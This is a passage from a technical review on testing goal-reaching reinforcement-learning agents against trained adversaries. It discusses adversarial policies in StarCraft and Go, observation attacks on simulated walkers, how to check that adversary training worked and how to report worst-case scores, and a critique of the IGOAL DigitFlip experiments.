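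An adversary may not need to take part in the agent's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that neither fight nor cooperate with the agents under test. On four StarCraft maps, the bystanders reduced the agents' win rates by 87% to 96%. In two driving simulations, the reductions were 80% and 40%.

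Training an agent further against the adversary that beat it can protect it from that adversary but leave it vulnerable to a new one. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner this way, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then froze the improved runner and trained a new blocker, which won at least as often as the first one had. The new blocker used a different tactic, tripping the runner by lying in its way.

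### Do defended Go programs survive new adversaries?

The most thorough evidence on such repairs comes from the board game Go. Go isn't a goal-reaching task, but its win rate is closer to a success rate than a locomotion reward is. The Go programs tested play far better than any human, so a general lack of skill can't explain their defeats.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo chooses each move by searching through possible continuations, and "visits" measure how much it searches. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and could still win at 10 million, even though the adversary loses to amateurs. A human expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

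*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to the program's practice games. In the second, the researchers trained another version over nine rounds, and in each round a new adversary attacked the program, which then learned to resist it. In the third, they built a program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's usual design caused the weakness. They then froze each defended program and trained adversaries against it.

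| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
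| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

New attacks beat every program, although the defences worked against the attacks they had been built for. The program from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, as long as it searched at least a little. Most of the new attacks that worked were variants of the same ring trick, and human players find the differences trivial. The exception, which produced the 91% in the first row, leads the program to give away two stones for no reason.

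Attacking also took much less computing power than training a program from scratch. The adversary that won 91% of games used 6% as much as its target's training, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%. Still, the defences increased the computing power an attack needed, and the undefended program was easier to beat at high search. Tseng and colleagues also found that, in their nine rounds, finding a new attack took about 18 times as much computing power as resisting a known one. They suggest that a program might become fully robust if it could train against a large enough collection of attacks.

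More recently, Peng and colleagues reported that existing defences did not stop their bystanders, though they based this on only a few experiments. Any claim that an agent has become robust therefore needs to be tested with a new adversary trained after the last change to the agent, not just the adversary that the agent trained against.

### When the adversary learns nothing

A newly trained adversary is informative only if its training worked. Most of the attacks above use policy-gradient methods, which compare each episode's return with an estimate of the expected return and reinforce the moves from episodes that exceed it. If the agent reaches its goal in every episode and the reward is all or nothing, the adversary's return is always −1, so no episode is better than any other and there is nothing to reinforce. The adversary ends training about as harmless as it began, and the agent's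 success rate stays near 100%.

This can easily happen with the agent from the previous section that fails only after five particular pushes in a row. With one attempt per episode, an untrained adversary that pushes at random has a 71% chance of never producing that sequence in a training run of 20,000 episodes, in which case it learns nothing. If the tester repeats the training five times with different random seeds, there is an 18% chance that all five adversaries learn nothing. The tester would then report a success rate of about 100% against five trained adversaries, even though the agent's worst-case success is zero.

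An adversary can learn from a win-or-lose reward alone. Gleave and colleagues' blocker did, even though random movement stopped the runner in less than 1% of games. Such a reward is least likely to work against the most reliable agents, because they fail too rarely for the adversary to start learning.

Researchers have recorded several such failures. In one, Sun and colleagues attacked an agent that scored 21, the highest possible score, in the Atari game Pong. Under attack by SA-RL it still scored 20, which looks like near-perfect robustness. Under PA-AD, with the same budget and number of training steps, it scored −21, the lowest possible score. SA-RL had not learned a good attack on images. Pong's reward is graded rather than all or nothing, so a graded reward does not guarantee that an adversary's training will work.

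In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of Go training, three of the intermediate programs also seemed unusually hard to beat. The adversary from the last round beat all three, and they concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. The separately trained adversary's 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, shown in the table above, is misleading for the same reason. The adversary from the last round won 42% of games against the same program, even when the program searched sixteen times as much.

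### Checking that the training worked

The tester should first check how the agent's success rate changed over the adversary's training, using a separate learning curve for each run. If a curve is still falling at the end, the tester stopped training too early. If it falls and then rises again, the final adversary isn't the best one. Czempin and Gleave trained adversaries in a laser-tag game for 50 million steps and found that their average performance got worse after 20 million. To handle such cases, the tester should save copies of the adversary during training, pick the most damaging one and run it again on fresh episodes.

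A success curve that stays near 100% is ambiguous, because either a robust agent or a failed adversary could produce it. As a control, the tester can run the same attack, with the same settings, on an agent known to have a weakness, such as one trained without interference or one with a planted flaw. If the attack can't lower that agent's success rate, its failure against the agent under test isn't evidence that the agent is robust. In a small enough task, the tester can make a stricter check by computing the exact best response and measuring how close the learned adversary comes to it.

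Passing this check only rules out an attack that doesn't work at all; it doesn't prove that the adversary found the agent's weaknesses. Andam and colleagues found that attack settings that suit one agent may not suit another. Flaws are also probably easier to find in an undefended agent than in a defended one.

Another easy check is to compare a trained adversary with existing ones. It should do at least as much damage as random noise, a simple untrained attack or an ordinary opponent with the same channel and budget. In Pong, random noise left the score at 21 and SA-RL did barely more damage, while an untrained attack that steers the agent away from its preferred action lowered the score to −10. This comparison alone would have shown that SA-RL had failed to find a strong attack. Adversaries trained against other agents are also worth trying, as the results for the three Go programs show.

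A tester can also make the adversary's problem easier by replacing the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. Suppose the agent succeeds if it gets within 5 centimetres of its goal, and define the margin as 5 minus its closest distance in centimetres. An adversary that increases the closest distance from 1 centimetre to 4 lowers the margin from 4 to 1. The agent still succeeds, but a reward that rises as the margin falls reinforces the adversary's progress.

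In *Winning a Won Game*, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use margins of this kind for robots that have to reach a target safely and stay there, including a four-legged robot that jumps a 25-centimetre gap. They train a disturbance policy alongside the robot's controller to find the worst case. One margin, ℓ(x), is zero or more when state x is inside the target. The other, g(x), is negative when the robot has failed, for example by falling. In simplified form, each time τ gets a value, which is the smaller of ℓ at τ and the lowest g up to then, and the robot's score is the highest of these values. The score is zero or more exactly when the robot reaches the target without failing first. The adversary also gets credit for near misses, because it can lower the score even when the robot still succeeds.

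Peng and colleagues gave their bystanders a graded reward for damaging the agents and delaying their task. On one StarCraft map, the bystanders trained for 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million under a traditional reward, and reduced the agents' win rate by an average of 80% instead of 20%. On another map, both rewards led to a 90% drop. The new method also used a network to estimate the reward from partial observations, so the graded reward may not account for the whole difference.

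When outcomes are partly random, an adversary trained with a graded reward may learn to reduce the agent's margin of success slightly in every episode instead of causing outright failure in a few. A reward for delay can also produce an adversary that slows the agent down without stopping it. Testers who train with graded rewards should therefore still use the agent's success rate to choose among the resulting adversaries and to report the result.

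If a graded reward isn't enough, the adversary can start on an easier target. The Go adversaries first learned to beat KataGo when it hardly searched, then moved on to stronger versions. For a goal-reaching agent, the tester could start with an earlier, less reliable copy of the agent or a larger budget, then make the attack harder in stages. Uesato and colleagues' predictor of falls similarly relied on earlier versions of their agent.

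Sometimes it is unclear why an attack failed. Czempin and Gleave found no successful adversary in the basic version of a simple pushing game. When they added a channel through which the two players could send each other meaningless signals, the same method found one. The agent in the basic game may have been robust because its opponent had few ways to influence it, or the search may have missed a weakness. In such cases, the tester should report how the adversaries trained and how they performed against the control agent, and describe the result as a failure to find a weakness.

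## How many trained adversaries to use, and how to report the scores

One adversary may fail to learn, so testers with enough computing power train several, with different settings and random seeds. Researchers haven't agreed on how many are enough. *UACER* uses one for each finished agent. Andam and colleagues cite earlier studies that used 30, 50 or 216, and used 2,328 in their own. Their adversaries falsify the observations of simulated walking and hopping bodies, and they score agents by reward, so the numbers below don't predict success rates in goal-reaching tasks. But the testing problems they reveal would arise there too.

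### Searching 776 settings

Before training an adversary, the tester has to choose settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. Andam and colleagues used grid search, which tries every combination of several listed values for each setting, on Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD, the three learned attacks on observations from the previous section. The computing times in the table come from a companion paper by the same researchers, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and cover one training method on one body.

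| Attack | Combinations of settings | Adversaries (three seeds each) | Training steps per adversary | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust SARSA | 144 | 432 | 0.2 or 1 million | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 2 million | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 2 million | 935 |

The agents also trained for 2 million steps, so each SA-RL or PA-AD adversary had as much training as its target.

Such a wide search is needed because the settings that work best against one training method are rarely among the best against another. Andam and colleagues tested this with PA-AD on agents trained by six methods. For each method, they listed the 5% of settings that lowered the reward most, about 22 of the 432. They then compared the lists in pairs, dividing the number of settings on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlaps were low, on a scale where identical lists would score 1 and two lists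 of 22 with five settings in common would score 0.13.

Chance may explain part of this. Two adversaries with the same settings but different seeds can turn out very differently, so even two searches against the same agent would produce somewhat different lists. Repeating the search on one agent would show how much of the disagreement comes from the seeds. Whatever the cause, a tester can't safely take the best settings from one agent and use only those on the next.

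A short calculation gives a rough idea of how many settings to try. If a fraction q of the possible settings produces a dangerous adversary, n settings chosen at random include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 2% of settings are dangerous, 30 random choices miss all of them 55% of the time, and 216 miss them all about 1% of the time. The tester needs 149 choices for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the tester doesn't know the percentage of dangerous settings in advance, and it can be zero for the settings on the list even if the agent has a serious weakness.

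### What a narrower search would have missed

The table shows results for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Each attack column gives the agent's reward against the strongest adversary of that type.

| Training method | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
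| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

SA-Reg penalises an agent for changing its action when its readings change slightly. Radial trains the agent on a pessimistic version of the usual objective. SA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an SA-RL adversary, and PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD adversary. WocaR-RL adds a network that estimates the value of each action under the worst false readings. Advis, Andam and colleagues' own method, uses ordinary training episodes to estimate how the agent would have scored under the worst false readings, then trains the agent to raise that estimate.

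PA-ATLA would look like the most robust method if it were tested only with SA-RL, which reduced its reward by 19%. It would also rank first, narrowly, if it were tested only with PA-AD, though that may be partly because it was trained against PA-AD. But Robust SARSA reduced its reward by 72%, which puts it behind Advis on that test.

Of the six agents, WocaR-RL had the highest reward on HalfCheetah without an attack (5,666) and the lowest under attack (−89). But Andam and colleagues left out the SA-Reg penalty, which earlier work usually combines with such methods, so that they could measure each method separately. In the companion paper, WocaR-RL with the penalty scored 4,786 on HalfCheetah without an attack and at least 4,397 under attack.

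The missing penalty also affects the comparison with Advis, which had the highest minimum score of the six methods on all three bodies. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the companion paper's combinations of SA-Reg with WocaR-RL and with Radial both have higher minimums than Advis. On Walker2d, the minimum was 4,444 for WocaR-RL with SA-Reg and 2,155 for Advis. Advis remains ahead of both combinations on Hopper. Both papers used the same number of adversaries, so even with a very thorough attack search, which method came first depended on which methods were compared.

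Across the 18 combinations of six methods and three bodies, Robust SARSA, the oldest attack and the one that takes the least computing time, produced the lowest score in ten, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, though the margins were often small. Leaving out PA-AD would have cut computing time by two-thirds and changed only one lowest score, from 4,111 to 4,119. A tester couldn't have known this beforehand, since PA-AD had been the strongest attack on three of the four undefended agents in Sun and colleagues' earlier comparison.

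### Mean, median, minimum and CVaR

Testing an agent against hundreds of adversaries produces hundreds of scores to summarise. In an invented example, two goal-reaching agents each face 20 adversaries. Agent A succeeds in 90% of episodes against each of 18 adversaries, 10% against another and 0% against the last. Agent B succeeds in 70% of episodes against each of ten adversaries and 60% against each of the other ten.

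| Summary of the 20 success rates | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.815 | 0.65 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Minimum | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The mean and median favour agent A, although one adversary stops it every time. The minimum favours B. CVaR is the average over the worst part of the list. To compute it for a fraction α of N adversaries, sort the agent's scores from lowest to highest and average the first αN:

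CVaR_α = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_k) / k, where k = αN.

Averaging the lowest fraction α of N scores gives the mean when α = 100% and the minimum when α = 1/N. With α = 10% and N = 20, it gives the average of the two lowest scores. A is ahead of B at α = 50% but behind at α = 10%, so the ranking can depend on the choice of α.

Andam and colleagues found a real case like this among five agents that each faced 432 PA-AD attacks. Only one agent never had a reward near zero. The mean and the median both ranked a different agent first, even though some attacks reduced its reward to almost zero.

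In their main comparison, Andam and colleagues computed CVaR for fractions from 1% to 10%. Advis scored highest at every fraction on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-Reg for fractions up to 2% but fell behind for larger ones, because SA-Reg did better than Advis against most of the strong attacks but much worse against the very strongest. They recommend a small fraction where even rare failures are unacceptable, and a larger one where performance against a broader set of attacks also matters.

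That advice needs a qualification, because the worst 2% of adversaries are drawn from the settings the tester happened to list, not from the situations the agent will meet. Suppose the tester in the invented example adds 20 adversaries that learned nothing useful, and agent A succeeds 90% of the time against each. Its CVaR for the worst 10% now averages four scores instead of two and rises from 0.05 to 0.475, although the agent hasn't changed and the two dangerous adversaries still exist. The minimum stays at zero. CVaR is therefore suitable for comparing agents tested on the same list of settings, but not for comparing figures from tests that used different lists.

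The mean estimates the agent's score against an attacker who picks one setting from the list at random, trains once and uses the result. But an attacker who can train five adversaries and keep the best has a 45% chance of getting at least one of the two that defeat agent A. The minimum matters most when attackers can search as thoroughly as the tester did, and it is the only one of these summaries that corresponds to the upper bound on worst-case success. Because the minimum depends on a single adversary, the tester should also report CVaR to show whether that adversary was an isolated case.

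The ordinary mean is the right way to average goal-reaching results over episodes before computing any of these summaries, since it is the success rate. Andam and colleagues ran each adversary for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This keeps a few unusual episodes from dominating a reward score, but with yes-or-no outcomes it would hide failures. An agent that reaches its goal in 80% of episodes would have an interquartile mean of 100%, because all its failures are in the discarded lowest quarter. An agent that succeeds in 20% of episodes would score zero.

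### The cost of a wide search

Testing all six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours for each body, or more than five days on a 64-core machine. This excludes the tests Andam and colleagues ran to choose the agents' own training settings. By comparison, training one agent on HalfCheetah took about one to five hours.

Random search takes less computing than a grid search. The tester draws each setting at random from a range and stops after a set amount of computing. Andam and colleagues compared the two using Robust SARSA attacks on PA-ATLA agents, with 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings against the grid's 144. None of the random searches found a stronger attack than the grid, but the larger ones came closer. Andam and colleagues prefer the grid for final results because it tries the same settings every time, which makes the test easier to reproduce.

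The experiment doesn't show that a grid is more efficient, because the grid tried more than twice as many settings as even the largest random search. It also covers only the attack that needs the least compute, out of three. The formula above may explain why small searches fell short. Seven random settings have a 30% chance of including one from the strongest 5%, while 56 have a 94% chance. A sensible compromise is to use a small random search to discard weak agents early and save the full search for the rest. Andam and colleagues did this with 20 randomly chosen adversaries.

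### How much training an adversary needs

A search over settings usually gives every adversary a fixed amount of training. Another way to measure robustness is to keep training the adversary and record how long it takes to beat the agent. Czempin and Gleave did this in two simple two-player games. For each method of training the agent, they trained five agents for 25 million steps, froze them, and trained three adversaries against each for up to 50 million steps.

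In their laser-tag game, the two players have the same abilities and each point for one is a point lost by the other, so an adversary has beaten the agent once the adversary's average return rises above zero. Against agents trained by self-play, adversaries reached this point in under 15 million steps on average, less than 60% of the agent's own training. Agents trained against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally took longer to beat as the number of opponents grew, although each increase helped less than the one before. Using 80 opponents nearly doubled the number of steps needed to beat the agent, but it took 81 times as much training in total, because every opponent trained for as long as the agent did.

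The result depends on when the measurement stops, because the adversaries of the self-play agents got worse with further training while the others kept improving. A tester who looked only at the adversaries after 50 million steps would conclude that the self-play agents were more robust, but the time to the first win shows the opposite. Czempin and Gleave attribute the reversal to unstable adversary training. An attacker can keep the earlier, winning copy, so the time to the first win is more informative than the final score.

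The second game, in which one player has to find out which of two landmarks is the other's target, has no obvious winning score, so Czempin and Gleave counted an adversary as successful if it earned more than the agent's usual opponents had by the end of training. Against agents that had trained with several opponents, adversaries needed at least 25 million steps of training to succeed, as many as the agent itself. Training an agent against 16 opponents gave no clear advantage over training it against two. Neither game measures success rates over many goals, but the same method would work for such tests. An evaluator could choose a threshold, such as a 50% success rate, and record how much training the adversary needs to push the agent below it.

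Tseng and colleagues later formalized this measure for Go. They define an agent's training-compute robustness as the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a stated share of games, when the adversary may use no more computing per move than the agent. Testers can only find an upper bound, since another way of training the adversary might need less computing. In Go, the computing used to train the agent is one such bound for winning half the games, because a copy of the agent would win half. This bound doesn't normally apply to goal-reaching agents, because the adversary has a different task and a copy of the agent wouldn't have been trained to interfere.

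The compute reported for training an adversary can depend a lot on what is counted. The adversary that won 78% of games against the transformer-based Go program took 2,632 GPU-days to train, 467% of the compute used to train the program. But 2,223 of those days went into an earlier adversary, which the researchers used as a starting point. The extra training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the program's own training compute. An attacker starting from nothing would therefore need the full 2,632 GPU-days, while one who already had the earlier adversary would need 409. Searching for settings that work also adds to the total. If only one setting in 50 works, an attacker who tries them at random needs about 50 training runs on average.

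If no adversary reaches the threshold, the tester should report the result with the amount of training it covers, for example "not below 50% within 50 million steps". Andam and colleagues trained many adversaries for at most 2 million steps each, while Czempin and Gleave trained a few for up to 50 million, so each test could miss weaknesses that the other would find.

### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to know about a robustness test, with Andam and colleagues' test of PA-ATLA on Walker2d as an example.

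| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Channel | The agent's observations |
| Budget | Each number in the observation can change by up to 0.05 at every step |
| Adversary's knowledge | The true state; Robust SARSA and PA-AD also use the policy network's weights |
| Settings searched | 144 for Robust SARSA, 200 for SA-RL, 432 for PA-AD, with the values listed |
| Training steps | 0.2 or 1 million for Robust SARSA, 2 million for the others |
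| Seeds and episodes | Three seeds per setting, 1,000 test episodes per adversary |
| Undisturbed score | 5,781 |
| Lowest score | 1,624, under Robust SARSA |
| Other tail scores | CVaR for fractions from 1% to 10% |

The undisturbed score belongs in the report because an agent that was never very good can also lose little under attack. On HalfCheetah, the Radial agent lost less than 1% of its reward, falling from 4,054 to 4,028, while Advis lost 14%, falling from 4,781 to 4,111, but still scored slightly higher than Radial under attack. A goal-reaching agent that succeeds 40% of the time with or without interference would look perfectly robust if the report gave only the loss.

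Testing at a single budget can also mislead. Under Robust SARSA on Hopper, Advis led SA-Reg by 640 points with a budget of 0.05, but by only 37 with a budget of 0.1. Results at the larger budget varied by around 500 points, so the 37-point lead means little. Testing at several budgets shows whether an advantage lasts as the interference gets stronger.

As with a fixed adversary, the report should say whether the researchers also used the adversaries to choose the agent. Andam and colleagues tested several versions of each training method against the full set of attacks, kept the best one, and reported its scores against the same attacks. This probably makes all six methods look somewhat more robust than they are, since the best version may have scored well partly by luck. Training new adversaries against each chosen agent, with seeds that weren't used to choose it, would remove this bias.

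## Competent adversaries the agent has not met: the DigitFlip and CLEVR-Play experiments

Training new adversaries against every agent takes a lot of computation and makes the scores hard to compare. A test that needs less computation uses a pool of adversaries that were trained once, checked for skill, and never used to train any of the agents. These adversaries should be harder to withstand than random noise, and an agent can't have learned to counteract their particular behavior.

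Purves and colleagues tried this on goal-conditioned agents in a 2020 NeurIPS workshop paper, which they posted online in 2022. They score agents by success rate, so their results bear more directly on goal-reaching than those of the locomotion studies.

### The two tasks

DigitFlip is based on a desk calendar whose digits are printed on cards. DigitFlip(n, r) has n digits, each between 0 and r, and the agent stands at one of them. Its two actions are FLIP, which raises the digit at its position by one and wraps r around to 0, and MOVE, which takes it to the next digit, or from the last digit to the first. The goal is a target setting of the digits.

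The agent can stand in n places and the digits can take (r + 1)ⁿ settings, so the number of states is

n(r + 1)ⁿ.

Purves and colleagues picked an easy, a medium and a hard version of DigitFlip by training ordinary agents with hindsight experience replay, before looking at how their own methods performed. The easy version, DigitFlip(4, 2), has 4 × 3⁴ = 324 states. The medium one, DigitFlip(9, 3), has about 2.4 million, and the hard one, DigitFlip(9, 4), has about 17.6 million.

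The adversary has its own position on a digit and the same two actions as the agent. Adding its position to the state multiplies the number of states by n, which gives 1,296 states in the easy version.

Because flips only go up, spoiling a digit takes far fewer actions than repairing it. Suppose the goal is 2011, the digits read 2010, and the two players take turns. The agent moves from the third digit to the fourth. The adversary, standing at the second digit, flips it from 0 to 1. The agent then flips the fourth digit as planned, but the display reads 2111. The agent now needs four actions, two moves and two flips, to undo the adversary's single flip.

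CLEVR-Play is a simulated tabletop. The agent pushes a small body called the point mass past movable objects to a target position, and succeeds when the point mass is within 0.1 units of the target. The agent and the adversary take turns choosing from the same nine moves, each of which changes the point mass's velocity or leaves it unchanged. CLEVR-Play adapts an earlier environment, CLEVR-Robot, in which the point mass could jump straight to any position. The full design adds a higher-level agent that would use these movements to follow instructions in ordinary language, but the experiments cover only the movements.

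Both tasks use the all-or-nothing reward from hindsight experience replay. CLEVR-Play is the easier of the two. Without an adversary, agents learned to succeed every time within about 1,000 training steps.

### Training against copies of oneself

Because an agent may learn to counter a fixed adversary and a random one may be too easy, Purves and colleagues use both random and competent adversaries in their tests. (They also credit Pinto and colleagues with suggesting a random adversary as a stand-in for modelling errors, but Pinto and colleagues argued for a learned adversary in place of a random or fixed one.)

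Overfitting worries them in training too, even when the agent practises against the strongest adversary. Their alternative is IGOAL, short for iterative goal-oriented adversary learning:

1. Train the agent against a random adversary.
2. After a set number of steps, copy the agent's network and use the copy as the adversary.
3. Continue training, and replace the copy with a newer one at regular intervals.

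A copy of the agent can play the adversary because both players have the same actions. In DigitFlip, swapping the two positions in the state gives the copy the adversary's point of view. The copy's target is then the setting furthest from the agent's goal. As the agent improves at reaching goals, so do its copies, which makes them better at moving the digits away from the agent's goal.

IGOAL agents also use a modified form of hindsight relabelling called EHER, for error-prioritised hindsight experience replay. The ordinary method picks substitute goals at random from those that the episode went on to satisfy. EHER prefers the goal g for which the agent's value estimate Q is most wrong, as measured by

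|reward + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, g, a′) − Q(s, g, a)|,

where s′ is the state that followed action a in state s, and γ is the discount. It does this half the time and picks at random otherwise. Always taking the largest error worked worst of all the mixtures tried. On hard DigitFlip, two of six agents trained with ordinary relabelling seemed to learn nothing, and EHER was faster and more consistent.

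A preference for large errors could be a drawback when an adversary interferes, because the most surprising steps will often be those in which the adversary happened to help. Relabelling already tends to overrate lucky outcomes. Purves and colleagues don't test for this drawback.

### What the experiments found

All the results are curves of success rate over training for groups of six agents, with a line showing the median and a band showing the middle half of the agents.

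In the random-adversary experiment on easy DigitFlip, one group of agents was trained and tested with a random adversary, a second was trained and tested with none, and a third was trained with IGOAL and then tested with the random adversary. The random adversary clearly lowered the first group's success rate. The IGOAL agents learned fastest and reached the highest success rate, above even the agents that never faced interference. The three groups ranked in the same order on CLEVR-Play.

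To test agents against competent adversaries, Purves and colleagues trained six adversaries independently with IGOAL. In each test episode, the agent faced one of the six at random, and it had met none of them in training. IGOAL agents did far better than agents that used EHER without IGOAL, which made hardly any progress.

The last experiment tested whether IGOAL works because the agent faces itself or only because its adversary gets steadily harder. Purves and colleagues trained a second agent in parallel with an IGOAL agent and used the IGOAL agent's policy as the second agent's adversary. The second agent never played itself, but its adversary improved at the same rate as the IGOAL agent's. The two agents' success curves were almost identical, and the researchers conclude that IGOAL works mainly because the adversary grows more competent.

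This shows that self-play isn't essential, but the benefit could still come from variety rather than growing difficulty. An adversary that improves also keeps changing, so the agent meets many different opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues found in locomotion tasks that agents trained with three adversaries withstood unfamiliar ones much better than agents trained with one. A further control could be to save all the copies from one IGOAL run and present them to a new agent in shuffled order. If the new agent did as well, variety would be the better explanation.

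### The missing test without interference

Surprisingly, agents do better with an adversary than other agents do without one. Purves and colleagues reject two possible explanations. Agents needed about twice as many steps to reach their goals in DigitFlip when the adversary was present, so it doesn't make the task easier. Its moves are also random, so the agents can't have learned to counter them.

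The table shows which combinations of training and testing they report.

| Training | No adversary in test | Random adversary in test | Held-out competent adversaries in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Both tasks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random adversary | Not reported | Both tasks | Not reported |
| IGOAL | Not reported | Both tasks | Easy DigitFlip |
| EHER without IGOAL, training opponents unclear | Not reported | Not reported | Easy DigitFlip |

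The most important missing result is the score of IGOAL agents without an adversary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that IGOAL agents succeed 98% of the time without an adversary and 94% with a random one, while ordinary agents succeed 90% and 86% of the time. The adversary lowers both groups' success rates by four percentage points. IGOAL would then be a better way to learn the task, but it would not change how much the adversary hurts performance.

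Results from locomotion make this plausible. Pinto and colleagues' adversarially trained agents earned more reward than ordinary agents when tested with no disturbance on four tasks. Dong and colleagues, who do report the undisturbed condition for every training method, found the same for their herd-trained agents on Hopper and Half-Cheetah.

The missing score might also be lower than the reported one. An agent that always takes its top-rated action can get stuck repeating the same few moves, and in a task with no randomness it stays stuck until time runs out. A random flip by the adversary could free it. The longer episodes don't rule this out, because an adversary can slow the agent down in most episodes and still help it succeed in a few it would have failed. An IGOAL agent has also never trained without an adversary, so it might depend on having one.

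### Two meanings of "competent"

"Competent" has two definitions in the paper. In the description of the tasks, a competent adversary is one that heads for the state furthest from the agent's goal. In the experiments, the term refers to skill rather than aim, and a competent adversary is one that achieves a consistent success rate of 1.0 against a random adversary.

Neither measures how well the adversary stops an agent. In DigitFlip, one wrong digit is enough to keep the agent from its goal, but an adversary that heads for the furthest setting tries to make all the digits as wrong as possible. It may leave a digit that the agent is about to correct and make another wrong digit worse. An adversary that kept a single digit wrong at the right moments might be better at stopping the agent but fail the paper's test of skill, because it would never reach a target of its own.

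The furthest setting isn't clearly defined either. Purves and colleagues put each digit n/2 flips from the goal, where n is the number of digits. For DigitFlip(4, 2) this gives two flips, which is the most that a digit with three values can need. For nine digits it gives four and a half, which isn't a possible number of flips. Since flips only go up, the furthest value is always one past the goal, and getting back to the goal from there takes r flips.

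A more direct measure would be how much the adversary lowers the success rate of reference agents it didn't train against. A tester could admit an adversary to the pool only if it lowered these agents' success rate by, say, at least 30 percentage points more than a random adversary did.

### How far the competent test reaches

IGOAL produced both the six adversaries and the agents that did best against them. The adversaries came from separate training runs, but the IGOAL agents had spent most of their training against similar opponents, with the same network design, starting routine and tendency to head for the furthest setting. The comparison agents may have seen nothing like them. The result shows that IGOAL agents can handle other IGOAL agents, but their lead over the comparison agents might have been smaller against a scripted blocker or an adversary trained with a different learning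 method.

It is also unclear what the comparison agents trained against. The description of the plot can be read to mean that they trained against the six competent adversaries themselves. If so, they failed even though they had already faced their test opponents, probably because an untrained agent facing a strong opponent almost never reaches a goal and so has little to learn from. That would be good evidence for starting with easy adversaries, but much weaker evidence about robustness, because the comparison agents would never have learned the task. The random-adversary experiment on DigitFlip is unclear in a similar way. According to the text, the comparison agents used ordinary relabelling, but according to the caption they used EHER. If the text is right, some of IGOAL's lead there may come from the difference in relabelling.

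No adversary trained against the agent under test, so the experiment doesn't approximate a best response. On easy DigitFlip, the researchers could have computed one exactly. With 1,296 states and 81 possible digit settings as goals, there are about 105,000 state-goal combinations, few enough for an ordinary computer to find the best response by repeated updating. The calculation would have given every agent's worst-case success and shown how close the six adversaries came to producing it.

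The small size of the task also limits the result. Purves and colleagues say that they evaluated IGOAL against random and competent adversaries in both environments, but they report the competent test only for easy DigitFlip. The text defines this version as DigitFlip(4, 2), while one caption gives DigitFlip(5, 3), which has 5,120 states. Either version is small enough for an agent to visit every state many times during training. Whether IGOAL would help in the hard version, which has 17.6 million states, remains an open question.

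Medians and quartiles are also poor measures of robustness, because with six agents the lowest score affects neither the median nor the band around it. If one IGOAL run produced a useless agent, the plot would not show it, but someone who trains and deploys a single agent would want to know about a one-in-six chance of failure.

### The average over a pool and its worst member

Drawing one adversary at random for each episode gives the agent's average success rate over the pool, which can hide a single dangerous adversary. An agent that always beats five of six adversaries and always loses to the sixth still scores 83%.

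A very high average success rate limits how badly the agent can do against any one adversary. If the average over K adversaries is m, the lowest success rate in the pool is at least 1 − K(1 − m), because at worst all the failures occur against one adversary. With six adversaries and an average of 95%, the agent succeeds at least 70% of the time against every one of them. If the average is 83% or below, the agent may lose to one adversary every time. With 20 adversaries, this is possible at an average of 95%.

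Testers can avoid the problem by recording which adversary each episode used. Purves and colleagues ran 200 test episodes at a time in their relabelling experiments. If the test against competent adversaries used the same number, each adversary had about 33 episodes, and the measured success rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points when the true rate was 90%. That is enough to reveal an adversary that wins half the time, and the tester could then rerun the worst one on fresh episodes.

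The average still estimates how the agent would do against a seventh adversary from the same training procedure, but six adversaries are too few to reliably reveal rare ones that defeat the agent. If none of the six defeats it, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 39% of training runs would produce an adversary that does. Lowering that figure to 10% would take 29 adversaries, none of which defeats the agent. Even a large pool gives no such assurance about adversaries from a different procedure.

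### Later tests with unfamiliar opponents

*Satellite Chasers* (Mehlman and Falco, 2024) avoids the problem of test adversaries that resemble the training ones. Its agent is a simulated spacecraft that is given a goal position about 40 metres away and must come within 3 metres of it, then return to its starting point. Two pursuers try to stop it, and the attempt ends if it comes within 1 metre of either.

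The spacecraft first learned to avoid stationary obstacles. Adversaries then trained against it, and after they had stopped learning, the spacecraft trained further against them. The test used two hand-written pursuers it had never met. One tried to collide with it, and the other tried to block its path. During training, both pursuers in an episode had followed the same policy, so the combination of tactics was also new.

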